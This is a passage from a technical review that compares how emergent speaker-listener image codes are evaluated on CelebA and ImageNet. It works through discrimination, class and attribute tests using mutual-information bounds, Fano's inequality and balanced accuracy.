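| Passes through CelebA when learning identities | about 240 | about 8 |

A new listener that sees each face eight times has much less chance to learn 10,177 identities than one that sees each face 240 times. This may partly explain why Chaabouni and colleagues report 44% accuracy on identities and Vital and colleagues only about 1%. If so, the lower score partly reflects the listener's limited training and is weaker evidence about the messages than it appears.

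Vital and colleagues also added a version of the tests in which each symbol has a fixed chance of being replaced by an "unknown" marker before the message reaches the new listener. The chance is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and it applies during both the listener's training and its scoring. On average, this leaves 7.5, 5 or 2.5 of the ten symbols. At 0.75, about one message in eighteen has every symbol replaced.

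The researchers built this version because they also trained some speakers with the same kind of random loss between speaker and listener, which gives a speaker a reason to repeat important information in several symbols. The masked tests can show whether that redundancy also helps a new listener with a different task. A loss rate of 0.5 removes everything about hair colour from half of the messages if the speaker puts it all into one symbol, but more of it gets through if the speaker spreads it over several.

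The lower limit on information still applies when symbols are missing, because an incomplete message can't carry more information about a picture than the complete one. If a new listener succeeds with half of the symbols removed, the complete messages must carry at least the information needed for that success. If the listener fails, the missing symbols may have carried the information it needed.

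## Can a new listener still find the image from the message?

The discrimination test repeats the speaker's original game with a new listener. Of the four tests, it is closest to what the speaker learned to do, so a speaker that won its own game should do well. Chaabouni and colleagues make the test harder than the game by raising the number of candidates from 1,024 to 4,096, where a random guess succeeds 0.02% of the time. Vital and colleagues also add noise.

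### One training step

The new listener trains on batches of 4,096 images and their messages. For each message, the target is its own image and the other 4,095 images are distractors. As in the original game, the listener scores images by their cosine similarity to the message, so each training step involves nearly 17 million comparisons.

A softmax function turns the 4,096 similarities for one message into the probabilities that the InfoNCE loss uses. It raises e to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

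To test the effect of noise, Vital and colleagues add a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, to each of the 2,048 numbers in the encoder's output. They do this for both the speaker's input and the candidates. A frozen speaker may then send a different message for the same photograph, and the listener has to recognise the target from an altered encoding. The noise should lower accuracy more for codes that depend on tiny differences between the encoder's numbers than for codes that depend on large ones.

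### What the loss says about information

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), the source of this loss, shows that it sets a lower limit on mutual information. With N candidates, an image X, a message M and the loss L measured in bits,

I(X; M) ≥ log₂ N − L

The cross-entropy limit from the previous section also applies to the target's place among the N candidates. A message can carry information about that place only by carrying information about the image. Identifying one of 4,096 equally likely candidates takes 12 bits, so a loss of 4 bits means that the messages carry at least 8 bits about the images.

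*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives the same limit differently. Mutual information depends on how common each message is overall, which is hard to calculate. The derivation instead uses the message's frequency within the batch, and on average this can only lower the result.

The limit can't exceed log₂ N, hence the 12-bit cap mentioned earlier. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states that the limit approaches the true value as the number of candidates grows without bound. For natural images, though, the true information is likely to exceed log₂ N, according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), so researchers use larger batches or a stored bank of extra distractors.

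The cosine lowers the limit much further. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation* also gives the ideal score for a message and an image. Up to a constant, it is the logarithm of how many times likelier the image becomes once the message is known. For a message that fits one photograph in 12,800, that logarithm is about 9.5, but a cosine only ranges from −1 to 1. Even if a listener gave the target a similarity of 1 and every other candidate −1, the softmax would give the target a probability of just 0.18%. The loss could then be used to prove at most 2.9 bits of information, even though the listener always ranked the target first. This calculation uses the formula as Chaabouni and colleagues print it. Many contrastive methods multiply the similarities by a scaling factor before the softmax, which would raise the limit.

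Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that researchers should not use InfoNCE to estimate mutual information. They propose a small change that makes the estimates accurate, although it didn't improve performance on downstream tasks when they used it to train image features. Their warning applies to anyone who treats log₂ N − L as the amount of information in the messages, but that quantity can still serve as a lower bound.

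Accuracy is more useful here because it depends only on which candidate ranks first, not on the size of the similarities. If a listener finds 88% of targets among 4,096 candidates, the messages carry at least 10.0 bits, by the formula for accuracies in the previous section.

### Scores

The table gives the percentage of targets that new listeners found among 4,096 candidates. The columns show how many candidates the speaker's original game had. All the new listeners are supervised, so "supervised" and "reinforcement" describe how the original listener learned.

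| Study, pictures and original listener | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues, CelebA, supervised | 56.3 | 66.5 | 76.6 | 83.6 |
| Vital and colleagues, CelebA, supervised | 18 | 31 | 39 | 44 |
| Vital and colleagues, CelebA, reinforcement | 15 | 33 | 47 | 62 |
| Vital and colleagues, ImageNet, supervised | 23 | 33 | 44 | 58 |
| Vital and colleagues, ImageNet, reinforcement | 37 | 64 | 80 | 88 |

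Even the lowest score, 15%, is more than 600 times the guessing rate. Vital and colleagues score their listeners on test images, so scores this high rule out a code like the random serial numbers.

When the original game had 1,024 candidates, new listeners found 88% of ImageNet targets using messages from speakers trained with reinforcement-trained listeners, against 58% for speakers trained with supervised listeners. On faces, the figures were 62% and 44%. In the original game, the two designs differ in both speaker and listener, so a higher win rate could come from either. Here the new listeners are of the same kind in both cases, so the advantage lies in the messages. Vital and colleagues conclude that the messages developed with reinforcement-trained listeners are better suited to describing noisy images. On faces, the advantage disappears when the speaker trained with only 16 candidates.

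The noise seems to matter a lot. Among 4,096 clean ImageNet candidates, the original pairs won 88% of rounds with a supervised listener and 97% with a reinforcement-trained one, a gap of 9 points compared with 30 in the discrimination test. Changing the listener may also contribute, because an original listener and its speaker adapt to each other.

The two studies disagree widely about faces. For speakers that trained with a supervised listener and 1,024 candidates, Chaabouni and colleagues report 83.6% and Vital and colleagues 44%. The amount of training can't explain this, since new listeners in both studies train for 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096. Three other differences might:

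- Vital and colleagues add noise, and noise hurts face codes in particular. When Chaabouni and colleagues added noise to the inputs of their original pairs, accuracy fell by 18.9% on ImageNet and by 37.9% on CelebA.
- Vital and colleagues' speakers were weaker to begin with. Their supervised pairs won 75% of rounds among 1,024 faces, against 89% for Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs.
- Chaabouni and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, don't say which images their scores come from.

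The new listeners' score of 83.6% is surprisingly high. Vital and colleagues' face-trained pairs won 88% of rounds among 1,024 candidates but only 65% among 4,096. Chaabouni and colleagues' original listeners won 89%, and their new listeners scored only about five points lower with four times as many candidates. A listener may learn more from a frozen speaker than from one whose messages keep changing. The scores may also include images that the new listeners trained on, in which case part of the 83.6% is memory.

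New listeners can also find some targets from incomplete messages. When Vital and colleagues hid each symbol with a probability of 0.5, new listeners found 36% of ImageNet targets from the messages of reinforcement-trained pairs and 16% from those of supervised pairs. They found 41% from the messages of speakers trained with the same rate of symbol loss, although with complete messages those speakers had scored slightly lower than the reinforcement-trained pairs without it, at 85% against 88%. Half of the symbols therefore carry much less than half of what the listener needs, unless symbol loss in training gave the speaker a reason to repeat itself.

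### How the candidates change the score

A discrimination score means little without a description of the candidates. Chaabouni and colleagues trained speaker-listener pairs on ImageNet with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates, then tested each speaker with its original listener on 16. All the pairs won more than 99.7% of rounds, and the differences between them were within run-to-run variation. With 1,024 test candidates, the same pairs won 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1% of rounds, respectively.

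The small test shows so little because two of its 16 random pictures rarely fall into the same group. By the formula for equally common groups at the start of the report, the three win rates correspond to speakers that sort pictures into about 3,700, 7,200 and 12,800 groups. With 16 candidates, such speakers would win 99.8%, 99.9% and 99.9% of rounds. The finest code has more than three times as many groups as the coarsest, but detecting the difference in this test would take many thousands of rounds.

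The kind of distractor matters as much as the number. Omoto and Taniguchi trained one speaker and listener together with 128 candidates on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They then tested the same pair with different sets of candidates on 5,000 photographs outside the training set. The distractors were either random or the pictures most similar to the target according to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The last column below applies the accuracy formula to the random sets.

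| Candidates | Random distractors | Look-alike distractors | Lower limit on information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.8% | 71.4% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 96.6% | 63.8% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 79.8% | 55.2% | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 49.8% | 50.8% | 5.1 |

Every row uses the same messages and the same listener. With 5,000 candidates, both kinds of set contain the whole collection, so the two scores should be equal. They differ by only a point.

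Omoto and Taniguchi conclude that accuracy reflects the set-up of the test and not the visual content of the messages. They therefore argue for a test in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, redraws the picture from the message. The scores vary, but they don't contradict each other. Every figure in the last column is a valid lower limit on the information in the same messages, and the highest is the most informative. A success rate of 98.8% among 32 candidates is weaker evidence than 49.8% among 5,000, because picking one picture out of 32 takes only 5 bits. Comparing success rates from different sets of candidates directly is misleading, as is reading 98.8% as a sign that the messages describe pictures almost completely.

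In the look-alike column, the pair failed in 28.6% of rounds among 32 candidates and in 49.2% among 5,000. The listener scores each candidate separately, so any look-alike that beats the target among 32 candidates also beats it among 5,000. Therefore, in about 58% of the failures in the full collection, the listener ranked at least one of the target's 31 nearest neighbours above it. In the other 42%, the listener ranked all 31 below the target but preferred a picture with a lower CLIP similarity to the target. The code evidently groups some pictures in ways that do not match CLIP similarity.

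The results in the random column also differ from the calculation with equal groups. A speaker with about 1,300 equally common groups would win 98.8% of rounds among 32 candidates, as this pair did, but only about 25% among 5,000, where the pair won about 50%. We would expect this if some messages fit many pictures and others fit almost none besides the target. The listener would then fail on pictures with common messages even in small sets, and succeed on pictures with rare messages even in large ones.

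Look-alike distractors also violate an assumption behind the information limit log₂ N − L, whose proof requires independent distractors. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that with dependent distractors, the formula gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on the true value. In the look-alike sets, the target is the picture that all the others were chosen to resemble. A listener trained on such sets could learn to choose the most central candidate without any message, and the result would then include information that came from the list rather than the messages. Chaabouni and colleagues and Vital and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing distractors at random, but their scores therefore don't show how well the messages separate pictures that are nearly alike.

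### Moving a code to other pictures

Chaabouni and colleagues' test of ImageNet-trained pairs on faces, mentioned earlier, kept the original listener, unlike the discrimination test. The results show how much a code depends on the pictures it developed with. Average accuracy among 1,024 candidates fell from 95.96% on ImageNet to 36.73% on CelebA. By the equal-groups formula, the code sorts ImageNet photographs into about 12,800 groups but faces into only about 400.

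Pairs differed much more on faces than on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 12.86 points compared with 0.49. The lowest and highest scores, 27.88% and 68.49%, correspond to about 300 and 1,300 groups. Chaabouni and colleagues think the spread suggests that the pairs developed different protocols, and the fall in the average suggests that the protocols remain specific to the kind of picture used in training.

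Testing on new people doesn't cause a similar fall in accuracy. With the official CelebA split, which puts different people in the training and test sets, face-trained pairs won 90.08% of rounds, slightly more than the 89.00% they won when the same people appeared in both. A face code evidently doesn't depend on recognising particular people.

The poor transfer could be due to the speaker or the listener. The ImageNet speaker may send nearly the same message for many faces, in which case no listener could tell those faces apart. Or the messages may differ enough, but the listener may never have learned which ones go with which faces. Training new listeners on the ImageNet speaker's messages about faces would help distinguish these explanations, but Chaabouni and colleagues report no such experiment.

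### No category required

Chaabouni and colleagues consider it an advantage that the discrimination test needs no human labels. Unlike topographic similarity, the test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which properties of a picture matter or how to measure the distance between two messages. It can therefore detect distinctions that no label describes, such as the shape of a forehead.

A high score from a new listener doesn't show that the messages contain anything a person would recognise. Omoto and Taniguchi point out that a test comparing encoded messages with encoded images gives the evaluator too much freedom, because the encoders can discard any image information that the messages lack. A new listener has the same freedom, because it trains the layer that processes the candidate images along with the message reader. If the messages convey only a few odd properties of each picture,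 that layer can learn to ignore everything else.

Even with the code of fourteen brightness comparisons from the section on winning without content, a new listener that learned the rule would find about 88% of targets among 4,096 clean candidates. That matches the best score in Vital and colleagues' table.

Chaabouni and colleagues picked the best of their ten ImageNet speaker-listener pairs by validation accuracy. It won 97.55% of rounds. New listeners did better on the discrimination test with this pair's messages than with the average pair's. On the classification test, the same messages gave the worst results of any setting, and the researchers suspect the protocol had become too specialised for the game.

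The opposite case is a speaker that sends only the exact ImageNet class. A person with a list of the classes could understand its messages perfectly, but a new listener would find the target among 4,096 random candidates only about 24% of the time, even without noise.

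## Does the message reveal the class of the image?

In the classification test, the new listener has to name the picture's ImageNet class or, for CelebA, the person in it, using only the message and no candidate images. New listeners named the right person 44% of the time in Chaabouni and colleagues' study and about 1% of the time in Vital and colleagues' study. Vital and colleagues concluded that the messages hold no particular information about class.

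The speaker gains nothing in the game by giving two photographs of ostriches similar messages. In the classification test, however, both photographs have the same label, and a new listener can classify an unseen photograph of an ostrich only if its message has something in common with the messages for the ostriches in the training set. The listener must also have had enough training to learn what those messages have in common.

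### Splitting the faces

The identity test depends on the reshuffled version of CelebA described earlier, in which the same people appear in the training and test sets. Vital and colleagues used the same version as Chaabouni and colleagues.

The sixth photograph of each person and every fifth one after it are held out, and the rest go into the training set. The held-out photographs of people with even identity numbers form the validation set, and those of people with odd numbers form the test set. Each person has about 20 photographs on average, of which about 17 go into training.

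As a side effect, the test faces come from only about 5,100 of the 10,177 people. The new listener can't use this, so a random guess still succeeds about 0.01% of the time. But it means that a given score is evidence of slightly less information in the message, as a calculation below shows.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of pictures whose class the new listeners named correctly. Vital and colleagues report scores to two decimal places, so "under 0.5" stands for a printed score of 0.00.

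| Candidates in the speaker's own game | Identities, Chaabouni and colleagues | Identities, Vital and colleagues (supervised) | ImageNet classes, Vital and colleagues (supervised) | ImageNet classes, Vital and colleagues (reinforcement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5 | under 0.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 64 | 23.1 | under 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 256 | 33.7 | about 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 44.0 | about 1 | 14 | 14 |
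| Random guess | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Chaabouni and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, but they show those results as learning curves and give no final scores, so only the face results allow a comparison in numbers.

Where the class scores are high enough to compare, they rise with the number of candidates in the speaker's own game. A harder game forces the speaker to make finer distinctions, and some of these evidently help identify the class. But the gain is much smaller on ImageNet than in the discrimination test. Between 256 and 1,024 candidates, the class score for the reinforcement-trained pairs' messages rose by one point, while their discrimination score rose by eight.

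The last two columns are also nearly identical, although the two kinds of speaker differ by 30 points in the discrimination test when they train with 1,024 candidates. The messages of the reinforcement-trained pairs convey something extra that helps a new listener find a noisy picture but doesn't help it name the class.

### Does 14% mean that the messages hold no class information?

Vital and colleagues take the low scores as strong evidence that the protocol "does not encode any particular information about the class of each image". Their explanation is that class is irrelevant to telling pictures apart, so sending it would not help the speaker.

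Their own results contradict this. A listener with 14% accuracy gets about 7,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs right, compared with about 50 if the messages contained no class information.

The score for the reinforcement-trained pairs also drops, from 14% to 11%, 7% and 3%, when each symbol is hidden with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This decline is clear in the paper's tables, although its text describes the results as the same with and without this kind of loss. Hiding symbols can lower the score only if the symbols contained information about the class that the new listener could use. Even 3%, from two or three surviving symbols on average, is about 30 times the guessing rate.

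Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, so it can show at least how much class information 14% implies. The accuracy formula in the section on new listeners is a form of this inequality for equally common classes. The reasoning behind the inequality has two steps.

1. Suppose that someone knows the new listener's answer and wants to find the true class. They first ask whether the answer is right. If the listener errs in a share e of cases, the reply to this question is worth h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) bits on average.
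2. If the answer is wrong, K − 1 classes remain, and picking out the right one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

The uncertainty that remains once the answer is known therefore can't exceed the sum of the two:

H(P | answer) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

The listener computes its answer from the message alone, so the message leaves no more uncertainty about the class than the answer does. Subtracting the right-hand side from log₂ K gives a lower bound on the message's information about the class.

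For ImageNet, K is 1,000 and e is 0.86. The first step takes 0.58 bits and the second takes 0.86 × 9.96 = 8.57 bits, for a total of 9.15 bits. The uncertainty before the message was 9.97 bits, so the messages carry at least 0.8 bits about the class. Reinforcement-trained speakers with 16 candidates score 7%, which gives a minimum of 0.3 bits.

Fano's inequality is based on the worst case, in which a wrong answer gives no clue to the right one and the true class is equally likely to be any of the other 999. Real classifiers rarely err like this, since they are more likely to mistake one terrier breed for another than for an hourglass.

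At the other extreme, every message could narrow the class down to seven equally likely ones. The best possible listener would then be right one time in seven, which is also about 14%, but the messages would carry 7.2 bits. An accuracy of 14% is therefore compatible with anything from 0.8 to about 7 bits, and more if the listener has not learned to use the messages fully. The listener's cross-entropy would narrow this range because it takes into account the listener's probabilities and not only its top answer, but both studies report only accuracy for this test.

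A message can therefore carry a lot of class information even when accuracy is low. Suppose the 1,000 classes fell into ten broad groups of 100, and a message identified only the group. A new listener would name the right class 1% of the time, but the message would supply 3.3 bits.

Emergent symbols may well work like this. Dessì and colleagues trained a speaker on altered pictures and inspected the photographs for which it used its most frequent symbols. One symbol went mostly to birds on branches, another to dogs indoors, and a third to objects that glow in the dark. A symbol for dogs indoors rules out most of ImageNet's classes but leaves more than a hundred breeds of dog possible. It also depends on where the dog is, which the labels don't record.

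The premise that class is irrelevant to the game is also too strong, since a speaker that sent only the class would win about 63% of rounds, as calculated at the start of the report. But other equally fine-grained divisions of the pictures are just as useful, so the reward does not favour class over them.

Vital and colleagues' supervised pairs that trained with 16 candidates won 61% of rounds among 1,024 new ImageNet photographs. By the equal-groups formula, their messages sort the pictures into about 940 groups, almost as many as there are classes. If those groups matched the classes, a well-trained new listener could name the class almost every time, but it did so only 8% of the time. So these speakers divide the pictures about as finely as the labels do, but mostly by something other than class.

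### How class gets into the message

If the reward doesn't favour class, the class information in the messages most likely comes from the encoder.

BYOL trains on altered copies of images in which the exact position and colour of things change but the kind of object usually stays the same, so the encoder's output keeps a good deal of information about the object. By Fano's inequality, the linear classifier's 74.3% accuracy, mentioned earlier, implies that this output carries at least 6.6 bits about class.

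Photographs with similar encodings give the speaker's LSTM similar starting states, so it assigns similar probabilities to each possible first symbol and will often choose the same one. Later symbols depend on earlier ones, and the messages may diverge after the first symbol. Unless training makes the speaker distinguish similar photographs, the messages will keep some of the encoder's grouping by class, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

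Vital and colleagues found that, in pairs trained without symbol loss, hiding the first symbol lowered the win rate by up to about ten points more than hiding any other. The first symbol may make a broad division that the later ones refine, but this result doesn't show that the division follows class.

Dessì and colleagues' speakers learned to process images by playing the game, and a comparison in that work supports the idea that the encoder matters more than the game. After training, the researchers froze each speaker's image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output.

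| Source of the image features | ImageNet photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Training on class labels | 76.5% |
| SimCLR, a method for learning image features without labels | 60.6% |
| Game with altered pictures, shared image component | 60.2% |
| Game with altered pictures, separate image components | 59.0% |
| Game with unaltered pictures | below 5% |

When pairs played with unaltered pictures, as Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs do, a linear classifier could recover very little about class from the features they learned. Altering the pictures differently for speaker and listener raised the classifier's accuracy to about 60%, almost as high as with SimCLR, which also learns by matching altered copies. The game alone evidently doesn't teach a network to sort pictures by class. However, Chaabouni and colleagues use a frozen BYOL encoder that was already trained on altered copies,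 and their speaker can't undo that training because only the layers after the encoder learn.

The encoder also limits what the test can find, because the message can't contain more information about the class than the encoder's output does. The message is long enough, since three of its ten symbols can specify one of 1,000 classes.

A new listener scores 14%, less than a fifth of the 74.3% that a linear classifier reaches on the encoder's output. Some of the gap must be class information that the speaker dropped or never used. Some may be information that the messages contain in a form the new listener could not learn in the training it got. The scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

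The ceiling for identities is unknown, because neither study reports how well a classifier can name people from the encoder's output. It could be low, because the encoder was not trained to tell one person's face from another's.

### Why do the two studies disagree about faces?

The gap between 44% and 1% is the largest disagreement between the two studies. By Fano's inequality, 44% accuracy on 10,177 equally common identities implies at least 4.9 bits of information, while 1% accuracy implies at least 0.05 bits. The 4.9-bit minimum falls to about 4.4 bits because the test faces come from only half of the people, and slightly further because some people have more test photographs than others.

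The two results do not contradict each other outright, because 0.05 bits is only a minimum and the messages could carry much more. If they narrowed each face down to about a hundred people, the best possible listener would also score 1%, and the messages would carry 6.7 bits. A score of 1% is still about 100 times the guessing rate. On 16,486 test faces, it means about 165 correct answers, where guessing would give one or two.

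Weaker speakers don't seem to explain why new listeners could name so few people from the messages in Vital and colleagues' study. Their supervised pairs did win fewer rounds on faces than Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs, but their speakers that trained with a quarter of their symbols hidden did better. When those speakers could send complete messages, they won 97% of rounds among 1,024 new faces, against 89% for Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs. New listeners still named only about 1% of people from these speakers' messages.

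The amount of training the new listeners received is a more likely cause. On faces, both studies use the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but Chaabouni and colleagues list batches 32 times as large. The table below shows what this means for each class. The last column gives the scores for speakers trained with 1,024 candidates.

| Study and pictures | Different training pictures per class | Times the listener sees an example of each class | Accuracy |
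|---|---|---|---|
| Vital and colleagues, identities | about 17 | about 130 | about 1% |
| Vital and colleagues, ImageNet classes | about 1,300 | about 3,800 | 14% |
| Chaabouni and colleagues, identities | about 17 | about 4,000 | 44.0% |

Vital and colleagues trained three times longer on ImageNet than on faces, although the faces have ten times as many classes.

Small batches also make each training step less informative. A batch of 128 faces includes at most 128 of the 10,177 people. For everyone else, the step only teaches the listener to give their names less probability. A batch of 4,096 includes about a third of the people, so its updates are much less noisy.

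More training can raise the score in two ways, with opposite implications for what the messages encode. It may give the listener time to discover a real regularity, such as a combination of symbols that the speaker tends to send for one person's photographs. The 44% would then be evidence that the messages carry identity information, and Vital and colleagues would have found 1% because they stopped training too early.

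But it may also give the listener time to memorise. In 240 passes, a listener with several million weights could learn many of the 169,444 training messages. Memorising them would raise the score only if Chaabouni and colleagues measured it on training faces, and they don't say which faces they used. If they used training faces, Fano's inequality would not apply, and the 4.9 bits would show only that the messages are distinct.

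They say they re-split the data because the official split makes identity classification on the validation and test sets impossible. This suggests that they used new faces, since the problem would hardly matter if they meant to score the training set.

Chaabouni and colleagues also mention that their original pairs were already starting to overfit the faces by the end of training, which points towards memorisation. The rise from 15.5% to 44.0% with the number of candidates fits both explanations, since finer codes have fewer messages in common and are easier to memorise.

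The 44% score for naming new faces is also surprisingly high. The discrimination score of 83.6% corresponds to about 11,000 equally common groups of faces, or about 15 training photographs per group. A listener could name 44% of new faces from the group alone only if nearly seven of those 15 photographs showed the same person. Neither the game nor the encoder's training rewards grouping photographs in this way.

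This calculation also has weaknesses. The messages may contain finer distinctions than the discrimination score shows. One person's photographs may also often come from the same occasion, with the same hairstyle and background. A speaker that described only hair and background would then still group them to some extent, and a new listener could name people without recognising any faces.

Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this. It would train two groups of new listeners on the messages of the same frozen speakers, one with batches of 128 and one with batches of 4,096, and score both on training faces and test faces. If the larger batches raise the score on test faces to around 44%, the messages carry identity information that Vital and colleagues' listeners were not trained long enough to learn. If they raise it only on training faces, the 44% mostly reflects memorization.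 Both research groups have released their code, and the listeners need only the stored messages, so the experiment would take little work.

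## Does the message reveal attributes such as hair colour or glasses?

A message that doesn't identify a person may still describe what the person looks like. The attribute test measures this with CelebA's 40 yes/no labels, which include hair colour, glasses, smiling, baldness and pointy noses. Published scores for complete messages range from 85% to 90%. These are much higher than the scores for identities, but a listener could get about 81% without receiving any message. Compared with that baseline, the messages distinguish men from women well. They convey glasses well if the speaker trained on a hard game, and hair colour only in part.

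### Forty questions per face

The new listener trains with binary cross-entropy on each of the 40 attributes. A probability above one half counts as "yes", and the score is the share of correct answers, averaged over all attributes. Vital and colleagues train a separate listener for each attribute, so the attributes don't have to share one network's capacity.

| Candidates in the speaker's own game | Chaabouni and colleagues | Vital and colleagues, supervised | Vital and colleagues, reinforcement |
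|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.0% | 85% | 85% |
| 64 | 87.9% | 86% | 85% |
| 256 | 88.8% | 86% | 86% |
| 1,024 | 90.1% | 86% | 85% |

In the first study, the score rises with the number of candidates. Chaabouni and colleagues report that it correlates above 0.90 with the pairs' win rate on new faces, as do their other ETL scores. In the second study, by Vital and colleagues, the attribute score was 85% or 86% for every speaker, including those trained with symbol loss, even though the speakers won from 30% to 97% of rounds among 1,024 new faces.

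### How much of the score is free

Many of the attributes are rare. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, report that 2.3% of the faces in CelebA are bald, 4.1% have a moustache and 6.5% wear glasses. A listener that always answers "no" when asked about baldness is therefore right 97.7% of the time. Always giving the more common answer for each of the 40 attributes yields an average accuracy of 80.6%.

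That leaves 19.4 points to gain. A score of 86% covers a little over a quarter of that distance, and 90.1% covers about half.

Chaabouni and colleagues also report the accuracy for each attribute. The table compares some of these with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The last column shows how many of the errors made by always giving that answer disappear once the listener has the message.

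| Attribute | Commoner answer | Speaker trained with 16 candidates | Speaker trained with 1,024 candidates | Errors removed, 16 → 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 58.1% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 84% → 87% |
| Wearing lipstick | 53.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 81% → 84% |
| Smiling | 52.0% | 79.5% | 83.6% | 57% → 66% |
| Eyeglasses | 93.5% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 15% → 77% |
| Blond hair | 85.1% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 21% → 46% |
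| Black hair | 76.1% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 9% → 31% |
| Brown hair | 79.6% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 6% → 25% |
| Moustache | 95.9% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 0% → 28% |

The messages greatly improve accuracy for lipstick but, for speakers trained with 16 candidates, do not improve it at all for moustaches, even though the two accuracies look similar. Seven attributes that split the faces fairly evenly, including the first three in the table, account for about three quarters of the total gain over the floor at 16 candidates and 58% at 1,024.

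The effect of a harder game is clearest for glasses. Accuracy rises by only four points, but that is most of the improvement that was still possible. Faces rebuilt from the messages support this, since they include glasses only when the speaker trained with many candidates.

Some of the rise in the other rows may not be real. The error rates that Zhang and colleagues give for a network trained directly on the photographs imply its approximate accuracy for each attribute. The network does better than the listeners on plainly visible attributes, with 98.8% for "male" and 99.7% for glasses. It does worse on vague attributes, with 78.5% for big lips and 77.6% for oval faces, while listeners with ten symbols from Chaabouni and colleagues' best-trained speakers get 82.1% and 80.8%.

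A message can't contain more about a face than the photograph does, so this result is odd. The comparison is loose, because the network's error rates come from frontal faces in the official split, where no person appears in both training and test. The listeners may have benefited from seeing other photographs of the same people, or their scores, like the 44% for identities, may include faces they memorised in training.

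### Hiding three quarters of the symbols

The floor also explains a puzzling result in Vital and colleagues' tests with missing symbols. The figures below are for supervised pairs trained with 1,024 candidates. The last column subtracts the 80.6% that can be reached without a message.

| Chance that a symbol is hidden | Targets found among 4,096 | Attributes correct | Points above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
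| 0 | 44% | 86% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 84% | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 83% | 2.4 |

With two or three symbols left on average, the new listener almost never finds the target, but it still gets 83% of the attributes right. That figure overstates how well the attributes survive damage to the message, because more than half of the gain over the floor is lost.

Very little information remains. Suppose the surviving symbols conveyed only whether the face has the label "male". The listener would then be right about that attribute every time instead of 58.1% of the time. If we assume, as an approximation, that everyone with lipstick or heavy makeup is a woman, answering "lipstick" for all women raises accuracy on that attribute from 53.0% to 88.9%, and answering "heavy makeup" for all women raises it from 61.6% to 80.3%. With the other 37 answers unchanged, the average rises by 2.4 points, to 83.0%. A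 single bit per message is therefore enough to produce the score in the last row, because it improves the answers for three overlapping attributes.

Vital and colleagues suggest instead that the scores are flat because the attributes are easy to identify for most faces, while the messages contain no information about them for the rest. This would limit every speaker's score to about 85%.

A minority of undecodable faces doesn't explain the 85% average, because a listener that learns nothing from a message can still get 80.6% of the labels right by guessing the more common answer for each attribute. If the messages gave all 40 attributes perfectly for some faces and nothing for the rest, about 77% of the faces would have to be undecodable to produce an average of 85%. The messages would also remove the same proportion of guessing errors for every attribute, but in Chaabouni and colleagues'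 results that proportion ranges from about 17% for narrow eyes to 87% for "male".

A weaker version could still be true, since blurred or oddly lit faces are probably harder for every speaker. Counting the wrong labels per face would show whether the errors concentrate on a few faces, but Vital and colleagues report only the average over all faces and attributes. The simpler explanation for their flat scores is that every speaker conveys a few coarse facts such as sex, and that better speakers mostly add detail that the 40 labels don't describe.

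### Telling a useful message from a useless one

A better score has to give no credit for the commoner answer. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) warns that plain accuracy on CelebA can favour the majority class and uses balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (true positives / all positives + true negatives / all negatives)

On this measure, always giving the same answer scores exactly 50%, however rare the attribute. Scores are much lower than under plain accuracy, and three image classifiers in that comparison reach only 57% to 63% on moustaches.

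In this example with invented counts, 650 of 10,000 test faces wear glasses. Four listeners answer whether each face wears glasses, and the last column gives the mutual information between their answers and the labels. The maximum is 0.35 bits, because so few faces wear glasses that the answer is already easy to predict.

| Listener | Glasses found (of 650) | False alarms (of 9,350) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Bits gained |
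|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 93.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Answers "yes" at random for 6.5% of faces | 42 | 608 | 87.8% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Cautious, with a useful message | 400 | 250 | 95.0% | 79.4% | 0.12 |
| Eager, with a useful message | 600 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 90.8% | 0.15 |

The eager listener's answers carry the most information of the four, but it is less accurate than the listener that ignores its message. The cautious listener is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one that ignores its message, a difference that would be too small to notice in an average over 40 attributes.

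Accuracy can mislead with real classifiers too. Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks on CelebA, one unweighted and one that gave the rarer answer more weight. The unweighted network missed half of the moustaches but still had an accuracy of about 97%. The weighted one missed only 3% but gave more false alarms, so its accuracy was about 92%, lower than it would get by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy was 74% for the unweighted network and 94% for the weighted one.

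Even balanced accuracy misses some information, because it depends on the threshold at which the listener answers "yes". If one message in ten raises the chance of a moustache from 4% to 30%, "no" is still the best guess for every face, so a listener trained with the ordinary loss never answers "yes" and gains nothing on either measure. The messages would still carry about 0.07 bits of information about moustaches, out of a possible 0.25.

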